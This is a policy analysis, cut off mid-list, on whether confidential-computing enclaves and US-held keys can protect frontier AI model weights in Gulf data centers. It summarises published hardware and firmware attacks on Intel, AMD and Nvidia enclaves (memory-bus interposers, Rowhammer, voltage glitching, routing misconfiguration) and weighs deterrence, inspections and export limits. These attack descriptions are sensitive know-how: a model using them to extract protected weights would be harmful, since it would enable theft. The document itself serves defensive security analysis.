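Two papers used Rowhammer, a technique that accesses memory so intensively that nearby bits change. In *GPUBreach* (2026), an attacker sharing a GPU with a victim could read the victim's model weights. Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory against Rowhammer, but *GPUThor* (2026) defeated it. Amir (2026) reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that the affected products were workstation GPUs. Neither paper attacked an enclave, and a data center could avoid this risk by never letting two customers share a GPU.

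Another 2026 attack interfered directly with the chip. Nvidia sold the CMP 170HX, a relative of its A100, with much of its computing power and memory disabled. Krohn (2026), in *FACEB13D exploit*, presented a way to restore both, and Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, said it was done by deliberately disturbing the chip's power supply. The result shows that someone with physical access to an Nvidia chip can sometimes undo limits set at the factory. But the A100 family predates Nvidia's GPU enclaves, so it doesn't show that the same approach would work on an H100 or a B200.

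### Attacks with software alone

A hostile operator might not need to open the server. *Fabricked* (2026) explains that AMD lets motherboard makers program some of the routing that carries data around the processor and relies on a separate security processor to check the settings. A host that gets misleading settings past that check can undermine SEV-SNP.

XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a research project on this part of AMD's processors, showed in September that a malicious host could achieve the same end with software alone. The host could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. For a key service, this attack is as serious as TEE.fail. It could also be much easier to hide, since it leaves no device in the machine for an inspector to find.

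Intel's enclaves have had software problems too. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper by academic and Google researchers on how a cloud host can infer sensitive data by watching how a protected machine uses shared parts of the processor. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance when they write software that runs inside the enclave, so the developers of a model's loader would have to follow it.

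### What the chip makers promise

Chip makers generally say their products are not meant to stop physical attacks on memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, says that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP" and that the company plans no mitigations. Intel likewise said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position.

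The companies therefore haven't broken a promise, but many customers have expected more than the companies offered. Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors rely on the data center's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, whereas many users adopt enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. The Gulf proposals would likewise use enclaves to protect weights from the people who control the building, even though Intel and AMD assume that those people are keeping it secure.

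### What updates can repair, and what needs new chips

Firmware updates can correct mistakes in an enclave's software. In August 2026, for example, Intel (2026) released updates for high-severity flaws in the software that manages TDX. A key service can require such updates. BadRAM showed that updates can also stop some physical attacks, when a check at startup can detect the tampering.

Manufacturers can revoke a stolen attestation key only if someone discovers the theft. In TEE.fail, the researchers extracted the key from a machine that had Intel's fully trusted status, so the status gave no warning. Revocation also doesn't fix the hardware, so the operator could repeat the attack on another server. Revocation is even less useful against DDRop, where the attacker steals no key and a genuine processor produces the false report.

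Fixing the weaknesses in memory encryption requires new processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption engine in its current CPUs through an update, and they expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic as of 2026. Chip makers do build physical defenses into other products. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, describes protection for the back of the silicon in AMD's Versal line, which consists of programmable chips rather than the server processors that run SEV-SNP.

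Until new processors arrive, Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept attestation only from machines in places they trust, either by verifying the location or by keeping a list of approved CPUs. Several blockchain projects are adopting these measures. A list would stop someone from using a key extracted from an unlisted processor elsewhere. But in the Gulf, the approved processors would be in a building the host controls.

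## Would the conditions secure model weights or only raise the cost of stealing them?

On current hardware, enclaves combined with keys held in the United States would make a model's weights harder and riskier to steal, but would not secure them against a host state determined to take them. Supporters of the technology disagree about whether it can secure weights or only make theft harder and riskier. If enclaves secured the weights, Washington could let companies send a frontier model to a country whose government it did not trust. If they only deter theft, the decision also depends on what that government would gain by stealing the model and lose if caught.

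### The claim that enclaves secure the weights

Jang wrote in a comment to the Commerce Department that enclaves can protect weights even from state actors with physical access, and that this protection does not depend on the honesty of the cloud provider's staff or on "the legal regime of the host country". If that were true, it would matter little who ran a data center in Abu Dhabi or which government could send police into it.

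The chip makers do not promise that confidential computing will fully secure model weights. NVIDIA's marketing page *What Is Confidential Computing?* lists preventing model theft in "third-party environments" as a key use. NVIDIA's technical guide, *Trust & Threat Model*, promises only that people with privileged access to the infrastructure cannot see weights or keys "through normal platform control". It excludes physical attacks, side channels, flaws in the program that runs the model, and a compromised administrator of the key service. Intel and AMD also exclude physical attacks on memory.

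Nvidia leaves weights unencrypted in the memory of most of its data center GPUs. Chugh, a technical blogger, quotes the company's reasoning that this memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools", but a government laboratory would have better tools.

Known attacks are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the conditions would secure model weights. TEE.fail and DDRop showed that a valid attestation report does not prove that the host hasn't tampered with the machine. Neither attack involved Nvidia's own CPUs, so they do not show that every enclave would fail.

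Outsiders also struggle to judge how strong the GPU enclaves are. Gu and colleagues call them a major step forward for secure AI, but say Nvidia's proprietary components still hinder security analysis. A developer therefore has to trust parts of the design that independent researchers have not been able to examine fully.

Critics worry that customers overestimate their protection. After the TEE.fail attack, Schneier wrote that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that anyone using these enclaves already trusts the data center's operator not to attack the hardware. They want that trust to be explicit and verifiable.

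People may also drop the strong claim's qualifications when they repeat it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a statement by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". An official who relied on that sentence might approve a site because of a protection that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all decline to promise.

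### The claim that enclaves make theft harder

The weaker claim is that enclaves stop remote intruders and most insiders, force a hostile host to tamper with hardware, and make it more likely that someone will notice. Many specialists say something closer to this. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks uneconomical, and Jain and colleagues describe the goal of their GPU memory defense as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

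Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, has called it a bad idea to use the technology to avoid trusting the host, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Glaze sees the technology's purpose as making it "technically too expensive" for anyone to force a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

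There is good evidence that confidential computing protects model weights from remote intruders and from administrators who have only a password, though both can still look for flaws in the software inside the enclave.

Enclaves protect less well against insiders with physical access to the machines. Battering RAM names rogue cloud employees and data center technicians among the likely attackers, according to SecurityWeek. Published estimates of how long the TEE.fail attack takes range from three to fifteen minutes, and a technician might be able to pass the work off as a repair.

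A hostile host can sometimes attack an enclave without tampering with hardware. In Fabricked, one of the software attacks on AMD's enclaves, the cloud provider's startup firmware skips two calls that should lock the processor's internal routing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat RAND's advice that developers aiming for SL5 should employ experts to search for unknown flaws in components like these.

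The claim that hardware attacks would be detected depends on who is guarding the building. The Ritual essay describes these attacks as "loud" because someone has to get equipment past the guards, install it on a live machine and retrieve the data, and several people will know. At an American company's data center in Virginia, one of them would probably object. In Abu Dhabi, the state could order the guards to open the door, and an employee who objected might have nobody safe to tell. Glaze's argument is similarly limited because it assumes that a cloud company fears the whistleblower who could ruin its business. The essay acknowledges that this reasoning does not carry over neatly to other legal systems.

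### Why one weak server is enough

A site with 100,000 GPUs could hold a copy of the model on each of its 12,500 servers. A thief needs to steal only one copy, and after that the protection on the other servers does not help.

This makes average figures for a site's security misleading. Suppose that guards and sensors would detect tampering 90% of the time on 12,000 of the servers, but only 2% of the time on the other 500, which are in a poorly watched hall. The average chance of detection is about 86%, but a thief who knows the building will go to the hall, where the chance is 2%.

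Small risks also add up across many machines. If each server had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among 12,500 servers would be about 71%.

The same problem extends beyond a single site. The Ritual essay points out that when several operators run the same program, one honest operator can reveal an error, but each operator is also another possible source of a leak. Using different kinds of chips adds more weak points. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Jang notes that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, each with its own security design, and that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A strict rule for Nvidia's GPUs in the Gulf would not protect a copy of the same model on less secure chips elsewhere.

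### When would theft pay?

A simple model helps show what enclaves can contribute to deterrence. For a host government deciding whether to steal a model, theft pays if:

V > C + pL

V is the value of the weights to the thief, C is the cost of the attack, p is the chance that the United States detects the theft, and L is the loss if it does. The thief keeps V even when caught, because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

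These figures are illustrative, not estimates. If the weights are worth $1 billion, the attack costs $1 million, and detection would cost the thief $20 billion, theft stops paying once the chance of detection reaches about 5%. If detection would cost the thief only $2 billion, the chance of detection must reach about 50% to deter theft.

| Value of weights (V) | Cost of attack (C) | Loss if detected (L) | Chance of detection needed (p) |
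|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $20 billion | About 5% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $20 billion | 4.5% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $2 billion | About 50% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $2 billion | 45% |
| $10 billion | $1 million | $20 billion | About 50% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $500 million | Even certain detection would not deter |

Making the attack a hundred times more expensive hardly changes the result. Cost alone would deter a state only if it approached the value of the weights, and RAND's 2024 report allowed for state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. The cost of finding weaknesses may also be falling. VentureBeat observes that attackers can now use AI models to probe systems at machine speed, work that once required experienced teams.

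Making an attack expensive may be enough protection against a criminal with a small budget, but enclaves help against a state mainly by raising the chance that an attack is detected or fails. For example, if half of all attempts failed, the first case in the table would need only a 2.5% chance of detection.

Keeping the keys in the United States helps with detection. A thief who forges an attestation report still has to ask the key service for the key, and the request leaves an entry in a log that the host cannot erase. A request from a server that should already be running would look suspicious, but the host could disguise it as a restart after a crash, and restarts would be routine at a site with 12,500 servers. The log would also show nothing unusual if the host took the weights from a GPU that had loaded them legitimately.

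The loss, L, depends more on policy than on hardware. Washington could withhold chips, investment or military cooperation, and losing all three could hurt a Gulf government far more than a stolen model would help it. But the threat deters only if the government expects Washington to carry it out. American officials might hesitate to punish a military partner for a theft they could not prove in public, and a government that expected them to hesitate would face a lower L when deciding whether to steal.

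The model omits several things that could change the result. A state that expects to break with Washington anyway has little to lose, so it might not be deterred even if it were certain to be caught. The same is true of whoever controls the building after a coup or an invasion. A third country could also bribe a technician at little risk to itself, though the technician would risk prison.

The value of the weights is uncertain too. A host that already has legal access to the model gains less from a copy, and the copy loses value as better models appear. The harm to the United States could be much larger than the thief's gain, for instance if the thief passed the weights to China. Security that makes theft unprofitable on average could therefore still leave Washington with more risk than it wants.

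### Enclosures that react to tampering

The most direct way to narrow the gap is to make the hardware resist physical attack. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip, its memory and a security processor inside an enclosure. If someone tried to open it, a self-contained circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs attestation reports. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

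This would protect the GPU memory where weights are now unencrypted. The *Security Architecture* part of Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard similarly calls for tamper protection around both the computing cores and the memory of AI chips. Today's commercial chips don't meet that requirement, and the draft's *Open Questions* include whether suitable chips will be available in time. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

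TEE.fail and DDRop attack the CPU's memory modules, so an enclosure around the GPU alone would not be enough. The enclosure would have to cover those modules too, or the GPU's attestation would have to stop depending on the CPU. Side channels need separate attention, because even a sealed enclosure can emit signals that reveal information. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says current standards rarely recommend adequate controls on such emissions outside classified facilities.

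Tamper-evident seals on server cases are a cheaper option. A seal shows that someone has opened the case, but it cannot erase a key, and a capable state might be able to replace the seal convincingly. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests having an outside body certify the site and installing sensors that detect physical access, and gives Apple as an example. Apple controls its hardware from manufacturing to operation, an advantage a Gulf site would lack, but Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that outsiders cannot independently verify Apple's process.

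### Vetted staff and inspections

American or jointly vetted staff would make a secret attack harder to organize. If two people from different employers had to be present whenever anyone opened a server, the host would need to deceive or recruit both. Vetted staff would also notice unexplained repairs and could report them abroad.

The staff would mainly be able to report what the host government did, because they could not stop it if it used force. It could expel them, arrest them or send soldiers into the building. Spies could also bribe or extort the staff, or get a chosen candidate hired. All three methods are on the RAND list of attacks that Nevo reproduces in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

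Companies can reduce what staff need to do. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators have no access to customers' data, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that an outside firm reviewed the design. The Ritual essay cautions that Nitro does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Software restrictions like these would let the security team concentrate on the people who handle the hardware.

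Inspections add little to the chance of detection unless they cover a large share of the servers. If a host has tampered with one server out of 12,500 and inspectors open 500 at random, they have a 4% chance of finding it. That is below even the 4.5% needed in the most favorable $1 billion example. Reaching 50% would mean opening 6,250 servers. These figures also assume that the device is still in place, but a host with advance notice could remove it before the inspectors arrived.

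Inspectors would do better to check the seals, camera recordings and repair logs for every server, and open only the servers that look suspicious. Unannounced visits would help, as would an agreement that the key service stops issuing keys if the host refuses entry. A host that blocked an inspection would then lose the use of the model.

### Lists of registered machines

Attestation identifies a machine's software but not its location. The Ritual essay gives the example of someone running the startup firmware that Google publishes on a computer in a basement, which would produce an Intel report that looks just like one from Google's data center. A list of registered machines would let the key service reject the basement computer.

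Intel has designed a system for this called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each processor has an identity that appears in its attestation reports, and the data center company signs a statement that it owns the processor with that identity. The key service accepts a report only if its identity matches the one in the signed statement. The tools were not yet available when the Ritual essay appeared, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD.

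Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also describe a more thorough method from Flashbots, where they both work. It checks the software that manages the virtual machines and times the responses to detect a machine that is secretly relaying them from elsewhere.

TEE.fail presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer. These methods would block that trick only if the list and the timing checks also covered the GPUs. If someone discovers that a registered processor's key has been stolen, the operator can reset the processor, which gives it a new identity and invalidates the old one.

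But the list is only as reliable as the company that keeps it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a colluding operator could take a registered machine out of the building and continue to produce valid reports until the signed statement expired or someone updated the records. A host could also attack the machine without moving it. An alternative called Proof of Cloud uses independent witnesses to confirm where each processor is, but according to the Ritual essay, checking processors one by one does not scale.

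### Limits on outgoing data

Limits on outgoing data work best against a remote intruder. At the 63 kilobytes per second implied by the Diffusion Rule's six-month test, a one-terabyte model compressed to half its size would still take three months to send out. IAPS notes that thieves could send the weights over the main network, the separate network for managing the machines, or a covert channel, so the limits would have to cover all three.

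Enforcing the conditions at a busy site would be difficult. FAI warns that monitoring methods designed for ordinary companies may not handle the volume of data in an AI data center. Operators may also be reluctant to shut down suspicious machines, because idle GPUs are expensive.

The limits protect the decryption key much less. At the same speed, someone could send out a 32-byte key in about half a millisecond, and the operator may already have the encrypted weights that it unlocks. A network limit also cannot stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* combines one-way data links with strict limits on physical access, so that a thief blocked by one restriction cannot use the other route.

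### Which security level could each combination reach?

The table gives rough judgments on RAND's scale, assuming that the developer and operator also follow RAND's other advice for each level, such as controls on software and staff accounts.

| Measures | Level against outsiders and ordinary insiders | Effect on the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves on current chips, with ordinary guards | SL2, with some protection at SL3 | Makes theft somewhat harder |
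| Also a list of registered machines and limits on outgoing data | SL3 | Makes it harder to use machines outside the approved site |
| Also vetted staff, seals and frequent inspections | SL3, with some protection at SL4 | May deter theft if the host has a lot to lose |
| Also proven enclosures that erase keys, covering CPUs, GPUs and their memory | SL4 | May prevent secret theft, but not seizure of the site |
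| A purpose-built facility of the kind RAND describes | SL5 | Uncertain if the host controls the land and the guards |

No combination fully meets SL4 with current chips, because RAND's conditions for that level include protection against physical attack. Even the fourth combination would conflict with RAND's condition on keys if the key came from the United States.

The effect on the host state needs its own column because RAND's scale ranks attackers by skill and resources, and a host's physical access depends on neither. The UAE may not match the leading cyber powers, but it can enter a building in Abu Dhabi at any time. A site could therefore reach SL4 against China and still be vulnerable to its host state.

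Reaching a high security level in the Gulf would also achieve little if the same weights were easier to steal in California. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few beginning to work on SL4. Unless developers have improved considerably since then, a foreign spy who found the Abu Dhabi site too difficult to breach could try the developer's own network instead.

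## Can frontier training stay in the United States while enclaves protect inference abroad?

Most frontier training could stay in the United States for now, but that would not protect the models that American companies run in Gulf data centers. Under the proposed split, the largest training runs would take place in the United States or closely allied countries, while foreign data centers would only run finished models inside enclaves. The chips that the United States licensed for Gulf companies in 2025 are too few to match the largest American clusters, but the planned sites are much bigger. A rule that allows inference but forbids training would also be hard to enforce, because modern training includes a lot of inference.

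### Frontier clusters at home, smaller ones abroad

In Egan's proposal, the fullest version of the idea, the United States and its closest allies would control the largest clusters, and American companies would supply "subfrontier" computing power to everyone else. Egan wants only the most trusted governments to host the most advanced training runs, because those runs may produce unexpected capabilities, including military ones. Australia and the United Kingdom qualify through AUKUS, their defense partnership with the United States. Egan bases this arrangement on Pine Gap, a top-secret site in central Australia where Americans and Australians have worked together under a 1966 treaty.

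Egan divides data centers by size rather than by what they do, so a subfrontier cluster in Abu Dhabi could still train smaller models. Egan does not propose enclaves to protect American models abroad. The plan to keep frontier training in the United States and protect inference abroad with enclaves therefore combines Egan's policy on clusters with Jang's proposal on enclaves.

In August 2026, Brookings began a project, with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, on which kinds of work can safely go to which countries. According to its first paper, security risks are greatest at sites that develop frontier models. The paper includes "inference for research" in that development, so a simple split between training and inference looks doubtful.

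### The Diffusion Rule's limits on location

The Diffusion Rule would have kept most computing power in the United States by limiting the share that companies could place abroad. An American company with the rule's broadest approval would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home and could have placed no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of close allies. For example, a company with the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s would have had to keep at least 1 million at home and could have put up to 140,000 each in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

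Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that 7% would probably have exceeded 320,000 H100s by 2027 for the largest companies. A foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought about that many by then, an amount they expected to be roughly a year behind the frontier.

These limits had a practical advantage because officials would have needed to know only how many chips a company had in each country, not what the chips were doing. But a percentage cap allows more chips as a company grows, and several companies could have built in the same place. Four companies with 320,000 H100s each in Abu Dhabi would have had a total of 1.28 million there. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that dividing the chips among companies would still reduce the risk, because a government would find it difficult to seize and combine separate data centers.

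BIS never enforced the limits, and it has not replaced them.

### How many chips would support frontier training?

In May 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offered rough thresholds for judging the Gulf deals:

- Tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be a manageable risk to American leadership, though enough for some worrying uses, such as modeling nuclear weapons.
- More than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course to build frontier-scale data centers.
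- More than 1 million H100 equivalents by 2027, all for one company, could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

They counted one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s, and the table applies that figure to all the Gulf's newer chips. Where only a site's power is public, the table uses an assumed 350 chips per megawatt, the ratio implied by the 2025 licenses. The figures for Humain's plan with Nvidia and its site with xAI come from *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). Some rows overlap, so they cannot be added together.

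| Approval or site | Status in late 2026 | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's 2025 license | Partly delivered by July | 35,000 | 88,000 |
| Humain's 2025 license | At least partly delivered | 35,000 | 88,000 |
| Humain's plan with Nvidia, up to 84 MW | First phase due to start | 27,000 | 68,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Due to open in 2026 | 70,000 | 175,000 |
| xAI and Humain, 500 MW | Announced | 175,000 | 440,000 |
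| Stargate UAE in full, 1 GW | Under construction | 350,000 | 875,000 |
| UAE–US campus, 5 GW | Under revision | 1.75 million | 4.4 million |

The licensed chips fall well short of the threshold of 400,000 H100 equivalents, but several of the plans exceed it. The threshold was for chips held by Gulf companies, so ownership matters too. According to Egan, the UAE deal reportedly allowed imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20% for G42 and the rest for American companies. G42's share alone would reach about 500,000 H100 equivalents in two years.

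Construction has been slower than the announcements suggested. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) quoted the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, who expected the first 200 megawatts to be ready by September 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still reported that the opening was expected in 2026.

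The largest plan, the UAE's 5-gigawatt project, is also changing, according to six people familiar with it cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) reports that the UAE now intends to replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Scattered sites suit inference better than one very large training run, but they would also put complete copies of a model's weights in more buildings.

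The American frontier has also moved. When Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote, the largest AI data center reportedly had around 200,000 H100s. In September 2026, SpaceXAI had about 780,000 GPUs across the company and planned to add another 660,000 by the end of the year (Morales 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). The thresholds could now be higher if the aim is to preserve the American lead, but they should be lower if the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach. According to research Egan cites, the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months.

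### Why inference is easier to send abroad

A model with a trillion parameters fits on one server with eight GPUs, and each server can handle its own users' requests independently. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs train the same model together. They repeatedly compute updates to the weights and combine them before continuing, so a slow connection can delay the whole cluster. xAI's cluster for training Grok 4 had 200,000 GPUs, according to Egan.

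Current enclaves suit inference much better than frontier training. Nvidia's protected connections cover up to eight GPUs on the B200 and 72 on Vera Rubin. A training run on 200,000 GPUs would span nearly 2,800 groups of 72, and engineers would have to protect the traffic between groups in some other way. Asad and Grunseid tested training in confidential mode on only one server. Enclaves are therefore unproven for frontier-scale training, which is a good reason for a developer to train in buildings it trusts. A Gulf company could still train its own models with confidential mode off.

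Distance is also a reason to keep training in the United States and run inference abroad, though a weaker one than it used to be. Brookings notes that inference works better close to its users, while training can happen almost anywhere. A signal through optical fiber takes a little over a tenth of a second to travel from Virginia to Abu Dhabi and back. That delay may be noticeable in a spoken conversation, but it makes no difference when a model works on a task for an hour. American data centers could serve many Gulf customers well, so the case for local inference depends more on power supply and on what host governments want.

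### What the division leaves exposed

Serving a model from Abu Dhabi still means sending its complete weights there. Keeping training in the United States means the training data, training software and any unreleased models stay there too, so a thief at a foreign site would get a finished model but not everything needed to train the next one.

Washington could strengthen this protection by allowing only older models abroad. If the computing power needed to match a given model halves every eight months, the figure Egan cites, then matching a year-old model takes about 35% of the computing power its developer used, so a stolen copy would save a rival less. But Gulf customers would probably resist paying for last year's model, and an old model could still be dangerous.

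The chips can be used for training as well as inference. Suppose an H100 performs 10^15 operations per second and a training run achieves 40% of that speed. The 35,000 chips licensed for G42, equal to 87,500 H100s, would then perform 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations per second. Egan cites an estimate that Grok 4 took 6.4 × 10^26 operations to train, more than any other model when it appeared in July 2025. G42's chips could do that much work in about seven months. If training efficiency has kept improving at the same rate, matching Grok 4's abilities in December 2026 would take them about seven weeks.

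Training a frontier model takes skilled people as well as computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that many countries seeking these chips lack such people, and they expect the United States and China to remain the main centers of AI. Theft would make the shortage less of an obstacle, because a host that stole an American model's weights could continue training it on the same machines instead of building a frontier model from scratch.

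### When inference is part of training

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, makes training difficult to separate from inference. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it often takes more machine time than adjusting the weights because the model writes each attempt one token at a time.

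A developer could split these steps between countries. It could send a half-trained model to Abu Dhabi, have the servers there attempt a million mathematics problems, and adjust the weights in California. The Abu Dhabi site would do much of the computation and receive a series of unreleased models, even though, under a narrow definition, no training would have taken place in the UAE.

Synthetic data generation is even harder to police. Developers use existing models to write or improve text for training new ones, which Egan lists among the reasons that computing power reinforces itself. A released model can generate this data, so developers don't have to send secret weights abroad. From outside the enclave, generating it would look much like serving one very large customer.

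Attestation could enforce part of the split between training in the United States and inference abroad. If the key service approves only a loader that runs the model and cannot change its weights, the developer has evidence that its own model is not being trained on those servers. But attestation cannot show what the model's answers are used for, and it does not cover servers that never contact the key service. A hostile host might also be able to fake the evidence, given the physical attacks on Intel's enclaves.

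Inspectors could also check the network. A site with fast links within each rack but slow links between racks would be poorly suited to a huge training run, and its operator could not easily hide a rebuilt network. The site could still generate data for reinforcement learning, however. Officials would probably have to examine the developer's own records to find out how much of the site's work was research.

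Restricting which models go abroad would be easier than restricting what the servers do with them. The key service records which encrypted file each server unlocks, so the United States could permit released models and forbid unreleased ones. This rule would block the split version of reinforcement learning for any new model, because the model's weights change before release.

Keeping frontier training in the United States would not stop sites abroad from generating synthetic data with released models, but the risk in that work is dependence on those sites rather than theft. Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions if important parts of the AI industry came to rely on sites abroad. A cap on the share of research computing done in any one country would address that risk more directly than an enclave could.

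### The shortage of power at home

American companies are looking abroad partly because they struggle to get electricity and building sites at home. Egan reported in 2025 that new data centers in Virginia had to wait four to seven years to connect to the grid. Local opposition has since grown. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area. It also notes that imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could cause further delays.

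The power shortage puts the most pressure on training, the work that would stay in the United States. Egan cites forecasts that training one leading model could require 5 or even 8 gigawatts by 2030. Five gigawatts is the planned capacity of the entire UAE campus. A developer could spread inference over many modest sites, but a training run needs most of its power in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections between them.

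Moving inference abroad would help keep training in the United States if it freed enough American power. Brookings cites a McKinsey projection that inference will use more energy than training from 2027. It also cites an analysis by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI that found the trend unclear, because developers may respond to higher demand by training larger models.

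The shortage may also ease. According to Brookings, the United States is already among the fastest countries at getting power to new data centers, and developers are building their own power plants beside them. In November 2026 the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for energy projects and sent it to the House (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, Associated Press).

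The Gulf also faces power constraints. The full UAE campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The UAE's main advantage is that its rulers can override permitting disputes. It builds nuclear plants only somewhat faster than the United States, taking an average of 8 years and 9 months compared with 10 years and 5 months, according to Egan.

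Egan would rather send any overflow of frontier training to Australia, which has plenty of land, sunshine and wind, while Britain's electricity is expensive. Training needs steady power, however, so doing it in Australia would require large batteries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly suggests that democracies should approve one another's infrastructure investments faster.

### What American companies plan to run in the Gulf

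OpenAI's public plans mostly describe inference. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the site could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population, and that the UAE would make ChatGPT available nationwide. In November 2026 it signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026). But OpenAI also presented Stargate UAE as part of a plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", and its announcement did not rule out training there.

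Other companies' intentions are less clear. xAI's 500-megawatt project with Humain would be large enough for serious training as well as inference. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and others about the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). A license or contract could limit these sites to inference, but a general expectation that companies will train in the United States does not bind them.

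On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened to discourage all such projects with a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, as Mollman (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. Trump gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described the threat as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

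A tax on every foreign data center would undermine the proposed division, because it would penalize inference abroad as heavily as training. It would also fit poorly with the agreement Trump announced in Abu Dhabi in 2025. An exemption for sites that only serve finished models would bring the tax closer to Egan's policy, but the government would then have to decide whether generating data for the next model counts as training.

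## Can enclaves also protect host states from US government access?

Enclaves can prevent an American cloud company from reading a Gulf customer's data, so the company has little to hand over if a US court orders it to disclose that data. They offer less protection if the US government pressures the chip makers, and they do not stop an American company from switching off the service.

An Emirati ministry that sends its files to an American model worries about both the model's provider and the US government, which can give that provider orders.

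### A selling point for American AI

Egan recommends that Washington promote privacy technology to ease other countries' "sovereignty" concerns, meaning their fear that American surveillance or courts could reach their data. Confidential computing is the main example. Egan argues that foreign governments have less reason to build complete AI systems of their own if even the cloud company cannot see the data. Confidential computing would also set American services apart from those of Chinese companies, which must share data with China's intelligence agencies on request.

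Recommendation 3 of IFP's advice to the Commerce Department is to combine confidential computing with data centers inside the customer's country. Only 33 countries had any public cloud computing for AI in mid-2025. In most other countries, a local site run by an American company would satisfy laws on where data must stay and give the host government legal authority over the building. Confidential computing would add a technical guarantee for governments that wanted one. The American company would still allocate computing power and monitor its overall use.

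The contrast with China is less clear than Egan suggests. IFP reports that Chinese companies sell "all-in-one" AI systems, which combine hardware with open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen and run on the customer's premises. Most buyers are in China, but Huawei and iFlytek advertise one such system in nearly 70 other countries. A ministry that owns the machine and has a copy of the model does not need an enclave to hide its questions from a remote provider, though it still has to trust the software.

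The United States has a firmer advantage in supply. IFP expected American companies to produce about 11 million AI data center chips in 2025, and it cites estimates of 200,000 to 805,000 for China.

### What US law can make a provider hand over

The best-known US law on this subject is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018 after an appeals court sided with Microsoft, which had refused to give American investigators data stored in Ireland. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, providers must now disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that control has replaced location as the test. Storing data in Abu Dhabi therefore gives no protection from a US order if an American company controls it.

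The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) describes the limits on this power:

- The law covers companies that offer the public communications, data storage or data processing. A cloud AI service appears to fit that description.
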